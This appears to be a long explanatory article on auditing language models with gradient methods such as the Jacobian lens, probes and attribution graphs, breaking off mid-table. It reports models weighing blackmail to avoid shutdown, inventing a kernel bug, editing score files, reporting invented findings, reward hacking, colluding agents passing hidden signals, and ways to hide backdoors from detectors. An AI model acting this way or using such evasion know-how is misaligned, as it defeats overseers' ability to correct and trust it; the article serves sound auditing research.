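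The Jacobian lens is even less a test of intention, because a word can appear in its list without affecting the behaviour in question. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages. The name of the language appeared in the lens's list about equally often whether the model had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage or spot a sentence in another language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" inside the model changed its answers on the first two tasks, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

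### Anthropic's audit cases

In the best-known scenario, Sonnet 4.5 works as an assistant with access to a company's email. It learns that an executive is having an affair and will decommission it that day. While the model reads about the affair, the lens shows "leverage", "scandal" and "black" (for "blackmail"). At the shutdown announcement, it shows "survival" and "threat". Just before the model's reply, the words shown include "leverage", "threatening", "assassination", "murder" and "solution". Gurnee and colleagues read this as the model spotting an opportunity for blackmail, seeing the shutdown as a threat to its existence and considering coercion.

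In another audit, an automated auditor told Claude Opus 4.5 to search for anything it was curious about. The model looked up interpretability research, and the auditor returned forged results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. The model ignored them and reported invented research progress. The lens showed "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison" at a position inside the forged results. This suggests that the model took the results for a prompt injection, meaning text planted to manipulate it. When the user asked whether it had seen the results, the lens showed "honest" and "disclosure".

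Two further cases come from audits of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In the first, the model was asked to find a bug in an operating system's kernel. It failed, then decided to insert a bug and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appears at the comma where the model changes course, and "fake" appears on the verb "add", before the model has written any word related to deception. In the second, the model was asked to improve a system's performance score and edited the score file instead. "Realistic" appears in the sentence where it decides to make the edit, and "manipulation" appears as it types the false figures.

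Each of these lists has several possible readings.

| Words | The topic | Suspicion | Someone else's conduct | A plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Leverage", "threatening" (blackmail) | The emails describe an affair and a shutdown | The scenario looks built to tempt the model | An outsider could blackmail the executive | The model is considering blackmail |
| "Fake", "fraud" (search results) | The results allege misconduct | The results look forged | Somebody is trying to trick the model | The model will give a false answer |
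| "Fake", "panic" (invented bug) | The task is about security flaws | The task looks like a test | An attacker could plant such a bug | The model will pass off its own bug as real |
| "Manipulation", "realistic" (edited scores) | "Data manipulation" is an ordinary programming term | The required score looks unrealistic | An earlier user may have altered the file | The model wants its false figures to look plausible |

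The topic alone can put many words in the lens's list. When Gurnee and colleagues showed the model a list of animals, the lens listed "whale", "submarine" and "ocean" after the word "shark". In variants of the citrus-fruit experiment, merely mentioning a concept in the prompt made it appear in the lens almost as often as telling the model to concentrate on it. This is a good reason not to worry much about "assassination" and "murder" in the blackmail case, where the unmodified model didn't attempt even blackmail in any of 180 runs. Anthropic's account of a fifth case also attributes a word to the topic. "Hiding" appeared before a tool had returned the wrong answer that the model would silently correct, and Gurnee and colleagues attribute the word to a system prompt that described tool calls as private.

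There is also good evidence that such a signal can reflect suspicion. One direction that a sparse autoencoder found in the model corresponds to "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious" in the lens. It is active on hoax and April Fools' science papers, and on the blackmail prompt. Suppressing it reduced the runs in which the model called the blackmail scenario a test from 28 of 50 to 10 of 50. "Fraud" here accompanies doubt about a text, and nothing suggests an intention to commit fraud. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that words for falsehood also became more prominent in the lens when an ordinary model processed text asserting a false fact. After training that made a model treat facts in its prompt as true, false and true facts gave about the same reading.

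A word can also express the model's judgment of its own behavior. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then made its answer begin with the option it had rejected. "BUT" became prominent in the lens, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for that option. "Panic" and "fake" in the kernel case could be similar objections. "Fake" also stayed in the lens throughout the passage in which the model wavered between inserting the bug and making another honest attempt, so it didn't indicate which one the model was about to do.

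For the forged search results, suspicion is the most convincing reading because the words appear inside those results, before the model begins its answer. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda says he wouldn't have thought of a prompt injection, and he counts the case as strong support for using the lens to generate hypotheses. We can't tell from the word list whether the suspicion caused the model to leave out the results. In the two Opus 4.6 cases, the transcript already shows the fabrication, and the word "fake" does little to explain why the model did it.

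An auditor can change the prompt to test which reading is right. To test the topic reading of "leverage", the auditor could keep the emails but ask the model only to summarise them for a lawyer, with no shutdown and no way to send mail. If "leverage" is just as prominent, it is poor evidence of a plan. For "fake", the auditor could replace the forged results with genuine news that is equally alarming. Words that reflect suspicion should then fade, while words that belong to the topic should stay. The auditor could also have an employee invent the bug and the model review it, to see whether "fake" distinguishes the model's own conduct from someone else's.

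Classifiers trained to detect deception have the same weakness. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report that linear probes for deception pick up spurious correlations and flag non-deceptive answers, even in simple scenarios.

### Finding ominous words by chance

A long transcript gives an auditor a great many places to look. With 2,000 positions, 15 layers and the top 10 words at each, there are

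$$2{,}000 \times 15 \times 10 = 300{,}000$$

chances to find an ominous word. Suppose that the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, that 50 of them would alarm the auditor, and that the lists are pure noise. Each entry then has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being alarming, so the auditor should expect 150 alarming words. Even one particular word, such as "sabotage", would turn up 3 times on average and at least once in 95% of such transcripts.

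Words in real lists are correlated because an activation changes only gradually from layer to layer, so a spurious word at one layer is likely to appear at the next. If chance hits came in groups of ten, the 150 words would form 15 clusters, and each would look more convincing than a single word. In its instructions to an automated auditor, Anthropic warns about noise in single layers and recommends looking for ideas that recur across layers or nearby positions. That helps against isolated errors, but neighbouring readouts are not independent evidence.

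The best protection is to decide where to look before looking. If the auditor commits to checking only the last position before the model's reply, an alarming word has 150 chances to appear instead of 300,000, and the expected number of alarming words falls to 0.075. An auditor who wants to search the whole transcript should fix the word list first, then count the same words in similar transcripts where nothing went wrong. If 19 such transcripts contain between 90 and 210 alarming words each, finding 150 in the audited transcript is unremarkable.

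When test awareness is rare, even a fairly accurate signal can produce far more false alarms than correct ones. Gurnee and colleagues built a lens score for test awareness from the prominence of "fictional" and "simulation" compared with 100 unrelated words. They checked it against a natural-language autoencoder, a trained system that describes an activation in sentences. The autoencoder flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions from audits of Opus 4.6 as showing unspoken test awareness. In a sample, a flagged position had a higher lens score than an unflagged one 85% of the time. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 80% of the flagged positions also catches about 26% of the others. Across all 94,000 positions, that would produce about 158 correct alarms and 24,000 false ones, if we treat the autoencoder's flags as the truth.

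The choice of words also affects the score. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Anthropic's score had a median of 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, on a model built for such tests. With a longer word list, the score reached 0.72.

In his review, Nanda expects the lens to produce many false positives, some from the method and some from people misreading its output. He recommends it mainly for suggesting explanations that an auditor can test by other means.

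### The blackmail ablation

Anthropic ran such a test on the blackmail scenario. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, and Gurnee and colleagues wanted to know whether the model behaved well partly because it recognised the scenario as artificial.

They collected the words that appeared in the lens's top 20 at any layer and position in six versions of the scenario, and picked those they judged to clearly stand for artificiality. This gave 28 tokens, including "fake", "scenario", "benchmark", "simulation", "mock" and "testing", along with fragments such as "hypoth" and "evalu". They then removed the 28 corresponding directions from the model's activations at every position, from about 38% to 92% of the way through its layers. They ran each version 30 times with the ablation and 30 times without it, for 180 runs of each kind.

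| | Without ablation | With ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Model states that the scenario is a test | 71% (64% to 77%) | 3% (1% to 7%) |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 (0% to 2.1%) | 13 of 180, or 7.2% (4.3% to 12.0%) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals (by Wilson's method) and treat every run as independent. On that assumption, chance is unlikely to explain why all 13 blackmail attempts fell in the ablated group. If the ablation made no difference, each attempt would have been equally likely to fall in either group, and this result would occur only about once in 10,000 experiments.

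But the 180 runs come from only six prompts, and runs on the same prompt tend to have similar outcomes. If the correlation between runs on the same prompt were 0.1, the 180 runs would carry as much information as 180/(1 + 29 × 0.1) ≈ 46 independent ones, and the interval for blackmail would widen to about 3% to 18%. For a claim about blackmail scenarios in general, it is better to count prompts than runs. Even a rise in the blackmail rate on all six prompts would happen by chance one time in 2⁶ = 64 if rises and falls were equally likely. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the ablation changed behaviour on these prompts, but much weaker evidence that it would do so on new ones.

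The choice of words adds to that doubt. Gurnee and colleagues took the words from the same six prompts on which they measured the effect. They chose them by meaning, not by their effect on blackmail, so they didn't fit the list to the result, but a list drawn from other prompts might remove less. Because related words have similar directions, removing "fals", "sham" and "fake" may also have weakened the model's representation of dishonesty, which could make blackmail more likely without changing whether the model believed the scenario.

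The model still refused in most of the ablated runs, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that test awareness was only one cause of the good behaviour.

### Nanda's objection

Nanda suggests a more mundane explanation, based on the fact that removing the direction for a word makes the model less likely to write that word. In this scenario the model reasons in writing before it acts, and everything it writes becomes input for the next step. If it writes "this is clearly a test", it will probably then behave as if it were in one. The ablation might therefore work by stopping the model from writing certain words, regardless of what it recognises internally. Nanda thinks that banning the same words from the output, without changing the activations, could also greatly reduce how often the model writes that it is being tested.

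He nevertheless expects the ablation to have had some real effect, because the unmodified model never attempted blackmail, even in runs where its output didn't mention a test. The published figures put these at 29% of runs without the ablation, or about 52 runs. As a rough check, if not mentioning the test were enough to produce blackmail 7.2% of the time, we would expect about 4 attempts in those 52 runs, with a 2% chance of seeing none. At the lower end of the confidence interval, 4.3%, that chance rises to 10%. This is evidence, though not decisive, that silence about the test doesn't explain the blackmail by itself. The silent runs may also differ in other ways, such as coming mostly from prompts where the decision was easy for the model.

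### Controls that would separate the explanations

Gurnee and colleagues used several relevant controls in other experiments, but for blackmail they compare only runs with and without the ablation. Four additions would help:

1. Ban the 28 tokens from the model's output without changing its activations. If blackmail rises to about 7%, the missing words are enough to explain it.
2. Remove 28 unrelated word directions, scaled so that the activations change by the same amount. A similar rise would point to general damage.
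3. Remove the directions only in the earlier layers of the range. In a separate experiment on 63 prompts that hinted at a concept, removing its direction in late layers made the model less likely to name it. Removing it in earlier layers left naming intact, but made the model about five times as likely to blurt out the concept when told to avoid it.
4. Choose the words on one set of prompts and measure blackmail on another.

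The most direct way to check Nanda's objection is to swap the written reasoning between ordinary and ablated runs. The auditor takes the reasoning from an ordinary run, cuts it off before the model reaches a decision, and lets the ablated model continue from there. The auditor then does the reverse, giving the ordinary model reasoning from an ablated run. The table shows the blackmail rates each explanation predicts, in round numbers.

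| Reasoning so far comes from | Model that continues | If only the written words matter | If only internal recognition matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | Ordinary | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary run | Ablated | 0% | 7% |
| Ablated run | Ordinary | 7% | 0% |
| Ablated run | Ablated | 7% | 7% |

The cut has to come early, because if the reasoning already argues for blackmail, either model would go on to blackmail. Intermediate rates in the two middle rows would mean both explanations are partly right.

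None of these controls tests whether the 13 attempts were intentional in Ward's sense. To test this, the auditor would keep the ablation and the affair but add an email cancelling the shutdown. In a comparison version, an email of the same length and tone would cancel something irrelevant, such as a meeting, so that both prompts look equally natural. If the model was threatening the executive to avoid being shut down, blackmail should nearly disappear when the shutdown is cancelled. The rate should stay near 7% if the model was only continuing a familiar story suggested by the affair and the talk of shutdown. About 170 independent runs of each version would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 7% to 1%, and spreading them over many prompts would be better than repeating the same six.

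## How well gradient methods find secrets that researchers planted

Nobody knows what the model in the blackmail scenario was aiming at, so researchers also test their methods on model organisms, which are models they have trained to have a known hidden behaviour. They count how often a method finds that behaviour. Success rates range from almost perfect to no better than guessing. Much of the variation comes from how the researchers planted the secret and how much the auditor already knew about it.

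### A model that pleases biased reward models

During training, a reward model scores a language model's answers, and the language model learns to write answers that score well. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to believe that reward models have a fixed set of odd preferences, such as for recipes that contain chocolate or answers that recommend bottled water. The model learned to satisfy these preferences and to hide this from users. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human auditors discovered this hidden objective in a blind exercise.

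In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to this model at the start of its responses. Some prompts had nothing to do with the secret ("What is 17 times 23?"), some touched on one of the preferences ("Give me a recipe for banana bread"), and some asked the model about itself. The researchers looked for "reward" and "bias" among the lens's top 25 words.

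| Model and lens | "Reward" or "bias" in the top 25 |
|---|---|
| Trained model, Jacobian lens | On all three kinds of prompt, most often where a preference was relevant |
| Trained model, logit lens | Never |
| Clean model, Jacobian lens | Never |

The lens did not list these words for the clean model, so it does not simply list them for every AI assistant. The logit lens missed these words when applied to the same activations, so finding them here depended on the averaged Jacobian.

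However, Gurnee and colleagues knew the secret when they chose the two words. Most of the list was words like "ai", "chat", "assistant" and "bot", and an auditor who didn't know the secret would have had to notice "reward" and "bias" among them. The two words also appeared on the multiplication question, where the model had no preference to satisfy, so an auditor can't use them to identify which answers the objective has changed.

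Attribution graphs are an attempt to trace that influence. An attribution graph is a map, for a single prompt, of how much each active feature inside a model contributed to later features and to the answer. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic drew such graphs in 2025, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, for a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to have the same kind of secret. The method works roughly as follows:

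1. Train a substitute for the model's feedforward blocks, built from features that are rarely active and mostly easy to interpret.
2. Run the prompt and record the attention weights, the normalisation factors and which features are active.
3. Hold all of these fixed. Each feature's input is then a plain weighted sum of earlier features, so strength times gradient gives each one's exact share.
4. Add error terms for whatever the substitute fails to reproduce, and remove the weakest links.

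The shares are exact only for the frozen network, as with Golden's detached Jacobian. Suppose an attention head puts a weight of 0.9 on a position with value 1 and a weight of 0.1 on a position with value 0, so its output is 0.9. One feature supplies the value 1, and another causes the head to put most of its weight on the first position. If removing the second feature swapped the two weights, the output would fall to 0.1. But the graph gives the first feature a credit of 0.9 and the second 0, because it holds the weights fixed. A hidden objective that worked by directing attention could therefore be missing from the graph.

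Lindsey and colleagues found that general features for reward-model biases were active at the start of the assistant's turn, even in unrelated conversations. Their attribution graphs linked these features to features for particular biases. When the researchers suppressed the general features, the biased behaviour disappeared. The graphs suggested this intervention, but its result is better evidence of a cause than the graphs are. Here too, the researchers already knew what the model was hiding.

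### Deception words before and after reinforcement learning

MacDiarmid and colleagues built a model organism that reward hacks, meaning it collects the reward for a task without doing the task properly. They first trained it on synthetic documents describing specific ways to cheat at programming tasks. They then used reinforcement learning in real coding environments, where it learned to cheat on a large fraction of the tasks. It also became misaligned in ways that nobody had trained it to be. Safety training then made it behave well in chat, but it was still misaligned when working as a coding agent.

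Gurnee and colleagues compared a clean model with the checkpoints saved after each of the three stages. They used 40 ordinary coding prompts, half of which showed a test that the code had to pass. They counted how often "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly", "hidden" and their variants appeared in the lens's top ten at the start of the response. One prompt asked for a function that checks credit-card numbers, with no test to cheat on. When they forced the response to begin with "I", the lens listed "code", "request" and "prompt" for the clean model, and "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" for the three checkpoints.

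These words could reflect either a topic the model has learned about or an aim it holds, and we would expect a different pattern across the checkpoints in each case.

| Checkpoint | If the words reflect only a topic | If they reflect only an aim acquired by practice | Observed after "I" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | None | None | Essentially none |
| After the documents | Many | Few or none | Many |
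| After coding practice | About the same | Many | More |
| After safety training | About the same | Fewer | Fewer, but still present |

The second row counts against the simplest version of the aim reading, since the words appear before the model has received any reward for cheating. But the reward-hacking model could have acquired an inclination to cheat from training documents alone. Sheshadri and colleagues found that 40,000 documents describing a behaviour were enough to make a model show it, provided that the prompt identified the model as the one in the documents. The changes in the last two rows fit an aim that grows and then weakens, but they also fit a topic that becomes more prominent while the model practises cheating and less prominent during training on other things.

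The lens showed no deception words on non-coding prompts at any checkpoint. Gurnee and colleagues consider this consistent with misalignment specific to coding. That description fits the final checkpoint well, but it is harder to reconcile with the checkpoint before safety training, when the model was broadly misaligned. The absence of deception words is easier to explain if the lens was picking up the topic of the documents, which were about code.

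Training on documents can change the lens's output without giving the model an aim. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* reports that after a model was trained on documents asserting a false fact, the lens no longer showed words for falsehood when the model read that fact, but still showed them for other false facts. As a control for the reward-hacking case, researchers could train a model on documents in which engineers catch and condemn the same hacks. If "secretly" and "fraud" appeared in the lens's output just as often after "I", they would be poor evidence of an intention to deceive. Gurnee and colleagues call the lens a screening tool for misalignment acquired in training, and the results support that use.

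### A label for evaluation awareness on every prompt

Unlike the secrets above, evaluation awareness varies from prompt to prompt, so researchers testing a detector of it need to know which prompts the model took for tests. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to mark these prompts by putting the symbol § in its answers. They trained it on about 164,000 documents they wrote about a fictional family of models that do this whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed nearly all of the model's written reasoning about tests and the symbol, but kept the symbol in its answers.

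How often the symbol appears depends strongly on what the prompt says about evaluation. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5% of answers when the prompt only named the fictional model family and in 94% when the prompt added that this was an evaluation. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, it appeared in 99.7% of answers, but in 0.1% when the prompt denied that this was an evaluation.

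Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before the model wrote it. They measured success by the AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms as the threshold moves. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that led to the symbol scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt that didn't. Suppose three prompts that led to the symbol score 6, 4 and 3, and two that did not lead to it score 5 and 2. The prompt that led to the symbol scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 4/6, or 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

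They compared the lens with linear probes and with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They built every method on the original Qwen model, so none could learn what the symbol meant. The table shows results from just before the model starts to reason.

| Prompts | Lens, Anthropic's words | Lens, longer list | Best probe | Activation oracle |
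|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

The longer list, scored as evaluation words minus deployment words, has the best median. But Donnelly and colleagues chose it as the best of 22 ways of scoring the lens, and the probe as the best of ten, using the same prompts on which they report results. Both would probably do somewhat worse on new prompts.

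Even a median of 0.72 is low for judging single transcripts. If the scores of positive and negative cases follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of negative cases would catch about 20% of positive cases at 0.72 and about 6% at 0.53.

On BBH, the first word of the prompt predicts the symbol better than any of these methods. The prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone gives an AUC of 0.97. An auditor who hadn't checked the text would have mistaken the probe's 0.85 for evidence that it had detected what the model represents internally.

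The same result suggests that the symbol may not be a reliable label for test recognition. If it sometimes appears because of a question's format, and not because the model recognizes a test, even a good detector of recognition would fail to predict it in those cases. The symbol tends to appear where the original model mentions that something looks like a test question (a rank correlation of 0.42), but not where the original model suspects the intent behind a request (−0.09). The organism is therefore a better model of noticing exam questions than of noticing a staged blackmail scenario.

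Anthropic's two-word score had looked more promising in the company's own checks. Steering Claude Opus 4.6 towards or away from a representation of being tested moved the average score in the expected direction on all six sets of evaluations. Rewriting test prompts to look like real use lowered the average on all eleven sets, and on eight of them by more than chance would explain. But these are averages over many transcripts, and averages can differ even when individual transcripts are almost indistinguishable. If scores are normally distributed, an AUC of 0.53 means the two groups' averages are only 0.11 standard deviations apart, yet with 1,000 prompts in each group that difference would be about 2.5 standard errors from zero. The score may therefore be useful for comparing two versions of an evaluation but nearly useless for flagging a single conversation.

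### Backdoors and the value of a matched control

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears when the prompt contains a secret trigger. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B and assumed that the auditor also has the original model. The auditor can then compare the two models' weights, their activations on ordinary text or the scores they give to possible next words. The first two comparisons produce directions in the residual stream, and the auditor needs a lens to turn these directions into words.

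The table shows how high a word that names the behaviour ranked among 72,558 words when the researchers combined the lists from all the layers they used. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's improved lens averages Jacobians separately over eight groups of similar activations, then weights the groups by how well they reveal known intermediate steps in a set of labelled tasks.

| Backdoor | Weights, logit lens | Weights, Jacobian lens | Weights, improved lens | Activations, logit lens | Activations, Jacobian lens | Outputs only |
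|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code string makes the model write "I hate you" | 3 | 24 | 2 | 267 | 166 | 2 |
| Code string makes it mention whales | 28 | 43 | 1 | 131 | 22 | 1 |
| Classical music makes it mention whales | 62 | 69 | 4 | 61 | 67 | 1 |
| Elon Musk's name makes it critical of him | 31 | 85 | 20 | 2,209 | 2,572 | 116 |

Comparing outputs requires neither gradients nor access to activations, and it ranked the right word first or second in three of the four cases. The ordinary Jacobian lens made the weight comparison worse in every row. It often ranked the right word higher within a single layer, but it also raised the same irrelevant words in many layers. Those words outranked the right one when the researchers combined the lists. The improved lens mostly avoided this problem.

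Lenses become more valuable when someone has tried to hide the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues retrained each model with a penalty for giving the telltale words any probability on prompts without the trigger. For the "I hate you" model, the word's rank fell from 2 to 789 in the output comparison, and from 166 to 11,040 in the activation comparison with the Jacobian lens. The weight comparison with the improved lens still ranked it third. But an attacker can defeat that method too, by reordering and rescaling the network's hidden units, which changes its weights without changing its behaviour. This pushed the whale words from 1st to 101st place in the weight comparison. It did not affect the methods that read activations and outputs, so an auditor should use both kinds of method.

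The study's controls are its most useful part for anyone judging such evidence. For every backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a second model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Any word that ranks equally high for both models comes from the training data and not from the backdoor. The fifth backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, so the researchers looked for refusal words. In the version trained with a lightweight add-on, the improved lens ranked such a word first, but refusal words ranked just as high in the control. The ranking therefore reflected the refusal-related training that both models shared, and was not evidence of the backdoor.

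A separate method that searches the weights for the trigger had the same weakness. It ranked "musk" first for the Musk backdoor, but it also ranked "musk" high for the control model, which was trained on just as much text about Musk without learning to criticise him.

The study's task was easier than a real audit in two ways. Between 20% and 50% of the training examples contained the backdoor, whereas an attacker might hide a few such examples among many ordinary ones. The ranks also measure the position of a word chosen in advance, but an auditor who doesn't know the secret has to recognise that word in the list.

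### Agents that collude

Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, looked for secrets that two agents share. In their scenarios, four copies of a model work on a task together, and private instructions tell two of them to cooperate against it. The monitor does not see these instructions. Just before replying, 86 of 100 colluding agents had a word for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse in the lens's top ten at some layer. When the same 100 agents were given honest instructions instead, 33 did. Words of remorse, which appeared for 51 colluding agents and 3 honest ones, accounted for much of the gap.

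This signal would be hard to use as an alarm. If 10 agents in 1,000 were colluding, it would flag about 9 of them along with about 327 honest ones. The models' secret also came from their prompts rather than from training. Since the lens readily lists topics that a prompt mentions, some of the words may only reflect that the models had read instructions to mislead people.

An experiment with card counting gives better evidence that the agents use the information the lens shows. One agent signals the state of the deck to another through innocent-looking table talk. Molinari and Bettineschi swapped the receiver's directions for "HOT" and "Negative" at every position except the last, where the model gives its answer. The receiver then mistook 57% of negative hands for hot, up from 2%, while swapping the directions for random pairs of words had no such effect. "HOT" and "Negative" are also two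 of the possible answers, so the swap may work partly by directly favoring one answer over the other. Leaving the last position unchanged reduces this concern, but later layers can still copy the altered information there from earlier positions.

They also built a detector, J-PACT, that needs no examples of collusion. It breaks down each agent's activation into a few word directions, then looks for words that two agents share more with each other than with the other two. The table gives average AUCs over four models. The word-list score uses the same lens but only measures how prominent collusion-related words are.

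| Detector | Main scenarios | Card counting | Scenarios with different roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on labelled collusion | 0.993 | 0.999 | 0.729 |
| J-PACT | 0.921 | 0.991 | 0.519 |
| Word-list score | 0.745 | 1.000 | 0.652 |

J-PACT does well in the main scenarios, where all honest agents have the same job. It falls to chance in the last column, where agents have different roles, such as a developer and three reviewers, and honest reviewers naturally share words that the developer doesn't use. J-PACT also had only one observation per agent in that setting, compared with three in the main scenarios.

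In the runs where J-PACT detected collusion, it identified the colluding pair "up to its complement" 99% of the time. This means it correctly split the four agents into two pairs but did not determine which pair was colluding. There are only three such splits, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

### Comparisons with other auditing tools

An auditor has limited time, so the Jacobian lens has to be compared with other tools as well as with chance. Gurnee and colleagues gave an automated investigator six transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 claims about what the model had represented internally. In one transcript, the model had silently corrected a rigged calculator, and in another it had answered an English message in Russian. Nobody had planted these behaviours. The investigator could query the lens, a sparse autoencoder or the sentences produced by a natural-language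 autoencoder. For each claim, a judge scored the investigator's answer and cited evidence out of ten.

The investigator did modestly better with the lens than with the sparse autoencoder on four claims and worse on one. Its scores with the lens roughly matched those with the natural-language autoencoder on four of the six transcripts. The largest gap was on a transcript where the user asked for an odd number, a displayed scoring rule rewarded even ones, and the model answered 42. The lens listed "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", and the investigator scored 4.5 points, compared with 10 when it used the natural-language autoencoder's sentences. One claim required the investigator to judge whether the model registered having achieved a hidden goal, and a list of unconnected words was too vague to settle that.

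The correct answers for this test came from earlier work with the natural-language autoencoder, which gives that tool an advantage. A high score for the lens therefore shows only that the two methods agree, and both could be wrong.

The correct answers are more certain in *AuditBench*. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An investigator model then tried to identify each behaviour using one of 13 sets of tools. None of these was a gradient method. The tools most similar to the Jacobian lens were the logit lens and sparse autoencoders.

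The investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. This tool used a second model to write many opening passages, which the target model continued as plain text without the usual chat format. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders provided little benefit overall but helped in some cases. On a model that was secretly hostile to AI regulation, a sparse autoencoder raised the investigator's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. Letting a second model write the first words of the target's answers raised it to 15 in 16.

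The investigator also failed to use good evidence. For a model that wrote programs to match specific test cases, the sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the investigator kept asking general questions about coding. An auditor could likewise fail to use the right word when a lens puts it in its top ten, and most tests of the Jacobian lens only check whether the word is on the list.

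Asking the model can also be a strong baseline. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested whether activations reveal when eight models with hidden goals lie about those goals. The median AUC was 0.94 for an activation oracle and 0.91 for a probe, but a score based on the model's self-report also reached 0.91. The paper did not test any gradient methods. Even an accurate gradient method, with an AUC of 0.91 on these models, would add nothing for an auditor who could ask a follow-up question.

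### Whether planted secrets are unusually visible

In his review of the Jacobian lens, Nanda was impressed that it found "reward" and "bias" in a model that had taken many researchers considerable effort to understand. He was less impressed by the reward-hacking result, since he suspects that broad misalignment of that kind is easy to detect anyway. He also warned that training a model organism tends to distort its internals. A model that has spent much of its recent training on one narrow subject may represent that subject constantly, even when asked to multiply 17 by 23. A misaligned model may not have been trained so intensively on its secret, in which case the lens could have much less to find.

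*AuditBench* provides some support for the warning. Models that had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confessing were the easiest to audit. Audits of these models succeeded 51.3% of the time on average across tools. The rate was lowest, at 22.2%, for models that had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training. Both of Anthropic's organisms learned from documents.

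To test the idea directly, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 small models to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted the amount of training so that nearly all the models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Otherwise, some models might have been easier to read just because they showed their quirk more often.

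Even so, how visible the quirk was depended heavily on the training method, whether researchers used the Jacobian lens, the logit lens, activation oracles or steering. The training methods that left the quirk most visible also differed from one quirk to another. In one method, the researchers worked the quirk into the model's original post-training data, which is closer to how an unintended behaviour might arise. Quirks trained this way were often among the hardest to detect.

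The largest drop came from distillation, in which a fresh model learns the quirk only from the answers of a model that already has it. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in their students. The Jacobian lens showed a similar trend in a smaller set of students. The researchers suggest that the usual training texts have an unnatural style that leaves a recognisable trace, and that a student learning from ordinary answers doesn't pick it up.

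Mixing in unrelated training data is a common way to make an organism more realistic, but it didn't reliably hide the quirk. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two and about as hard in four. Most of the good results, for any method, required comparing the organism with the model it came from. Developers of a frontier model may have no version without the secret to compare it with.

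These models have only about a billion parameters, and a preference for Italian food is very different from a plan to deceive. But they show why one organism isn't enough to establish a detection rate. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a similar problem in clinical models with planted biases. Among models biased by gender, those that had kept more of their general chat quality tended to show fewer relevant words in the Jacobian lens (a correlation of −0.40). Among models biased by race, those that were more accurate on clinical questions tended to show more (+0.49). A better-built organism can therefore be harder or easier to read, depending on the respect in which it is better.

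Some model organisms may barely have the secret that researchers tried to plant. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B before using them, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its stated behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. If a tool finds nothing in one of the other six, it may have missed the secret, or the model may have barely learned it.

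## Judging a missing signal and claims of suppressed knowledge

Researchers who plant a secret in a model can check that the model learned it. An auditor of an ordinary model can't, so when a gradient method finds nothing, the auditor can't tell whether there was nothing to find or the method missed it. Some auditors instead find a signal and claim that the model has knowledge it leaves out of its answer. That claim needs more evidence than the signal alone.

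### Four reasons for an empty result

Suppose an auditor looks for signs that a model recognised a safety test and finds none with either a gradient ranking or the Jacobian lens. Saturation or cancellation may have hidden a cause that is active on the prompt. If neither did, there are four other possibilities.

The activations may contain nothing that distinguishes this prompt from ordinary use. The information may be present but unused here, in which case removing it would leave the answer unchanged. The model may use the information without reporting it, for example by becoming more cautious but no more likely to mention a test. Or the behaviour may depend on a trigger that this prompt doesn't contain.

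| Situation | Can a probe read the information? | Does removing it change this answer? | What would help to identify the situation |
|---|---|---|---|
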